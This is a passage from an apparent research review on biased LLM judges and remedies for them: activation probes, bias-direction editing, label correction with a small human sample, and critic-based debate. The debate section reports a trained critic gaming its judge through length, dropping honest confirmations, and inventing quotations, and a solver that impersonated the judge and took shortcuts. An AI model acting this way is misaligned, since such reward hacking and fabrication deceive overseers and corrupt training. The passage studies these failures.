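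Much of that accuracy may come from length, since choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

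The researchers also found and removed a direction in the activations that tracked length, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. The measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with human labels didn't improve. To reduce position bias, they switched off a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. This reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

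In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered judges' scores by changing the judges' internal activations. They compared a judge's activations on an answer with and without a cue such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Adding the difference to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score as the cue would have done, and subtracting it from those for an answer with the cue brought the score close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The difference calculated for one bias worked much less well on another, so a developer would need to find each bias first. The researchers present this as a test of what causes the biased scores, not as a repair.

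A similar edit had a modest side effect in models that answer questions instead of judging answers. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), subtracting a bias direction lowered the rate of biased answers by up to 42 percentage points. Accuracy on questions without a misleading cue was 94–98%, compared with 99% after a random edit of the same strength.

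Internal signals can also identify verdicts that need rechecking. Xu and colleagues used them to predict when a cue would lower a judge's score by at least one point. On three new benchmarks, the predictor ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained policies with DPO on labels from either the judge's verdicts or the probe. On 80 held-out LLMBar pairs, a small policy ranked the better answer higher 46% of the time when trained on the verdict labels, 79% on the probe's labels and 83% on human labels. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored about as well as training on the probe's labels, so the policy may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

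The probe needs human labels from the same kind of data, and it helps most when length strongly predicts which answer people prefer. On two benchmarks where a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, the probe did no better than the judge's own score. Many developers use judges this way during reinforcement learning.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Developers can also leave the judge as it is and measure its errors on a sample of pairs that people have labelled. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 70% of them. People and the judge then both label another 200 pairs, chosen at random from the same source.

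1. On the 200 pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 69% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time.
2. The difference, 14 points, is an estimate of the judge's systematic error.
3. Subtracting it from the judge's 70% gives a corrected preference of 56%.

In a fitted reward model, the bonus for the longer answer would then fall from 0.85 points to 0.24.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same idea at every training step. The gradient is the change to the model's weights that a batch of labels calls for. Let H be the average gradient from the human labels on the small sample, J the gradient from the judge's labels on the same pairs, and P the gradient from the judge's labels on the large pool. The full correction is

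P + (H − J).

When the judge and the human chose the same answer, their labels give identical gradients for that pair, so only pairs on which they disagreed contribute to H − J.

The full correction is noisy. If the judge and the humans disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, the corrected 56% has a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. The 10,000 AI labels have therefore added little, and another million would barely help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled sample. Frankel and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

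ABC-Align therefore accepts some bias in return for less noise. It uses

a·H + b·P + (1 − a − b)·J,

which equals the full correction when a and b are both 1. The bias that remains is (1 − a) times the judge's bias, whatever the value of b. With a very large pool, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the part of the variation in the human labels that the judge's labels can't predict. S is about 0.16 in the example, so a bias of 14 points gives an a of 0.96, almost the full correction. With a bias of 2 points and the same S, a is about 0.34, and roughly two thirds of the bias stays in the labels.

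B is unknown in practice, so for reward models and DPO, the method adjusts a and b after each step to reduce an estimate of the total error. It splits the human sample in two and compares the judge's apparent bias in one half with the gradient from the other, so that noise is not mistaken for bias.

### How well the correction worked

Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align on artificial data, where the true reward was a known weighted sum of 20 features. They created a biased judge by shifting the weights in a fixed direction. They then trained a reward model on 50 trusted labels and 5,000 of the judge's labels. When the bias was small, ABC-Align was almost as accurate as training on the judge's labels alone and more accurate than training on the trusted labels alone. As the bias grew, ABC-Align gave the trusted labels more weight, and its accuracy fell gradually.

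They then trained a reward model on Skywork preference pairs, keeping the original labels for a small share and treating those as human labels. In most runs, they simulated the judge by flipping labels at random, which doesn't test whether the method removes a blind spot. With 20% of the judge's labels flipped and original labels on only 1% of the pairs, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 64% using the original labels alone.

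A smaller test, with a trusted share of 5%, replaced the simulated judge with real reward models. Their disagreements with the original labels concentrated on features such as length and formatting. The table includes PP-SSL, an earlier method that always sets *a* to 1 and adjusts only *b*.

| Source of the other labels | Agreement with original labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
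|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, including the last, where the labels came from an untrained scoring layer. Those labels agree with the original ones no more often than chance, so they should add almost nothing, yet ABC-Align scored five points higher than training on the trusted labels alone. Some of the benefit must come from chance or from another effect of the method on training. The results have no margins of error.

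The researchers also trained policies. In a DPO experiment on UltraFeedback with 5% trusted labels, the policy ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for PP-SSL. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI, so this experiment recovered an AI's preferences, not people's. The simulated judge again made only random errors. In a GRPO experiment on grade-school mathematics, an answer check provided the trusted reward for some prompts and a reward model scored the rest. Accuracy was 72.1% with 5% of the prompts checked and 75.2% with 30%, both about 1.5 to 2 points above PP-SSL.

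### What a human sample can miss

The correction assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the data. Even a random sample may miss a small category. In Yue and Vance's experiment, 17 of the 750 training questions were about the capitals of former states. A random sample of 38 questions, about 5%, would have had roughly a 40% chance of including none of them. H − J would then have carried no information about that category, and the judge's false rejects would have stayed in the labels.

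A sample that includes one or two such questions may not be enough either, because a and b apply to the whole gradient. If a judge is always wrong in the same direction on 2% of pairs and unbiased on the rest, its average bias is only 2 points. The method would then leave most of the error in place, as in the example above, because noise is the bigger problem across the data as a whole. A developer can collect more human labels for a category and correct it separately, but only after suspecting that the judge gets that category wrong.

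Collecting more human labels does not help if people make the same mistake as the judge. If both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time, their labels agree on average and the estimated bias is zero, but the reward model still learns a bonus of 0.41 points for the wrong answer. The correction can only bring the labels closer to human preferences, so a developer who wants them closer to the truth needs trusted labels based on ground truth. Frankel and colleagues did not test a missed category or an error shared by people and the judge, so both failures are deduced from how the method works.

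### Rewarding a critic for finding errors

When people can't reliably check the answers, another model may be able to help the judge. In debate, a critic argues against each answer before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as might happen when a developer uses an older model to train its successor.

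The policy writes a solution and then, under a different prompt, a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and the model trains on both roles. The answer key serves only to measure accuracy.

With the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the earlier runs without one. It also stayed near its peak for much longer, instead of falling while the reward rose, and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. Debate closed about 45% of the gap to training on the answer key, which reached 77.3%. The two-point gain matters less in practice than avoiding the later fall, and it is less certain than the researchers' estimate of 99.9% suggests, because their calculation treats several answers to the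 same problem as independent.

A critic helps if it lowers the judge's acceptance rate more for wrong answers than for right ones. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, the judge accepted 90% of right answers and 95% of convincingly wrong ones, so J was −0.05 once only convincing errors were left. If critiques lowered these rates to 80% and 60%, J would rise to 0.20 and training would again favour right answers. But if the critic could get the judge to reject nearly every answer, right answers would earn almost the same reward as wrong ones and the policy would learn little.

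In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it wrote more. This kept the training stable but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think an unrestricted critic will probably learn to exploit the judge.

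Even with a limit, the critic did not check solutions honestly. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because arguing brought a higher reward. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also made minor objections to the wording of problems. The solver no longer impersonated the judge, as it had without a critic, but it still took shortcuts.

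With the weakened judge described earlier, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

Simpler changes did worse than the judge alone. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy learned to exploit it faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver brought no improvement.

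Debate has had mixed results elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections. They suspect the policy had little to learn because the problems were easier. They also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake. With essays or advice, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

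The table puts these remedies alongside those from earlier sections.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | | |
| Warning or self-review | A judge that can recognise the bias | Self-review fixed only 28 of 106 errors caused by fake citations |
| Training on pairs that expose bias | A list of biases and pairs with known winners | JudgeBench accuracy fell by up to 4 points |
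| Removing a bias direction | Access to the judge's activations | Removing length bias didn't improve agreement with people |
| Reading the judge's activations | Access to the activations, and human labels | No gain when judges scored single answers against a rubric |
| Committing to an answer first | A judge that can usually solve the task | Made a small judge of programs worse |
| **Labels** | | |
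| Checking answers against a key | Known correct answers | Left summaries and other open tasks uncorrected |
| Correction with human labels | A random sample of trusted labels | Should miss absent categories and errors people share (untested) |
| **Training** | | |
| The policy's own majority vote | A policy whose agreement signals correctness | Rewarded wrong trivia answers from an overconfident policy |
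| Length penalty | A measure of quality besides length | Trivia accuracy fell from 56% to 41% |
| Debate | A critic that trains with the solver, and a word limit | Without the limit, the critic won on almost every problem |
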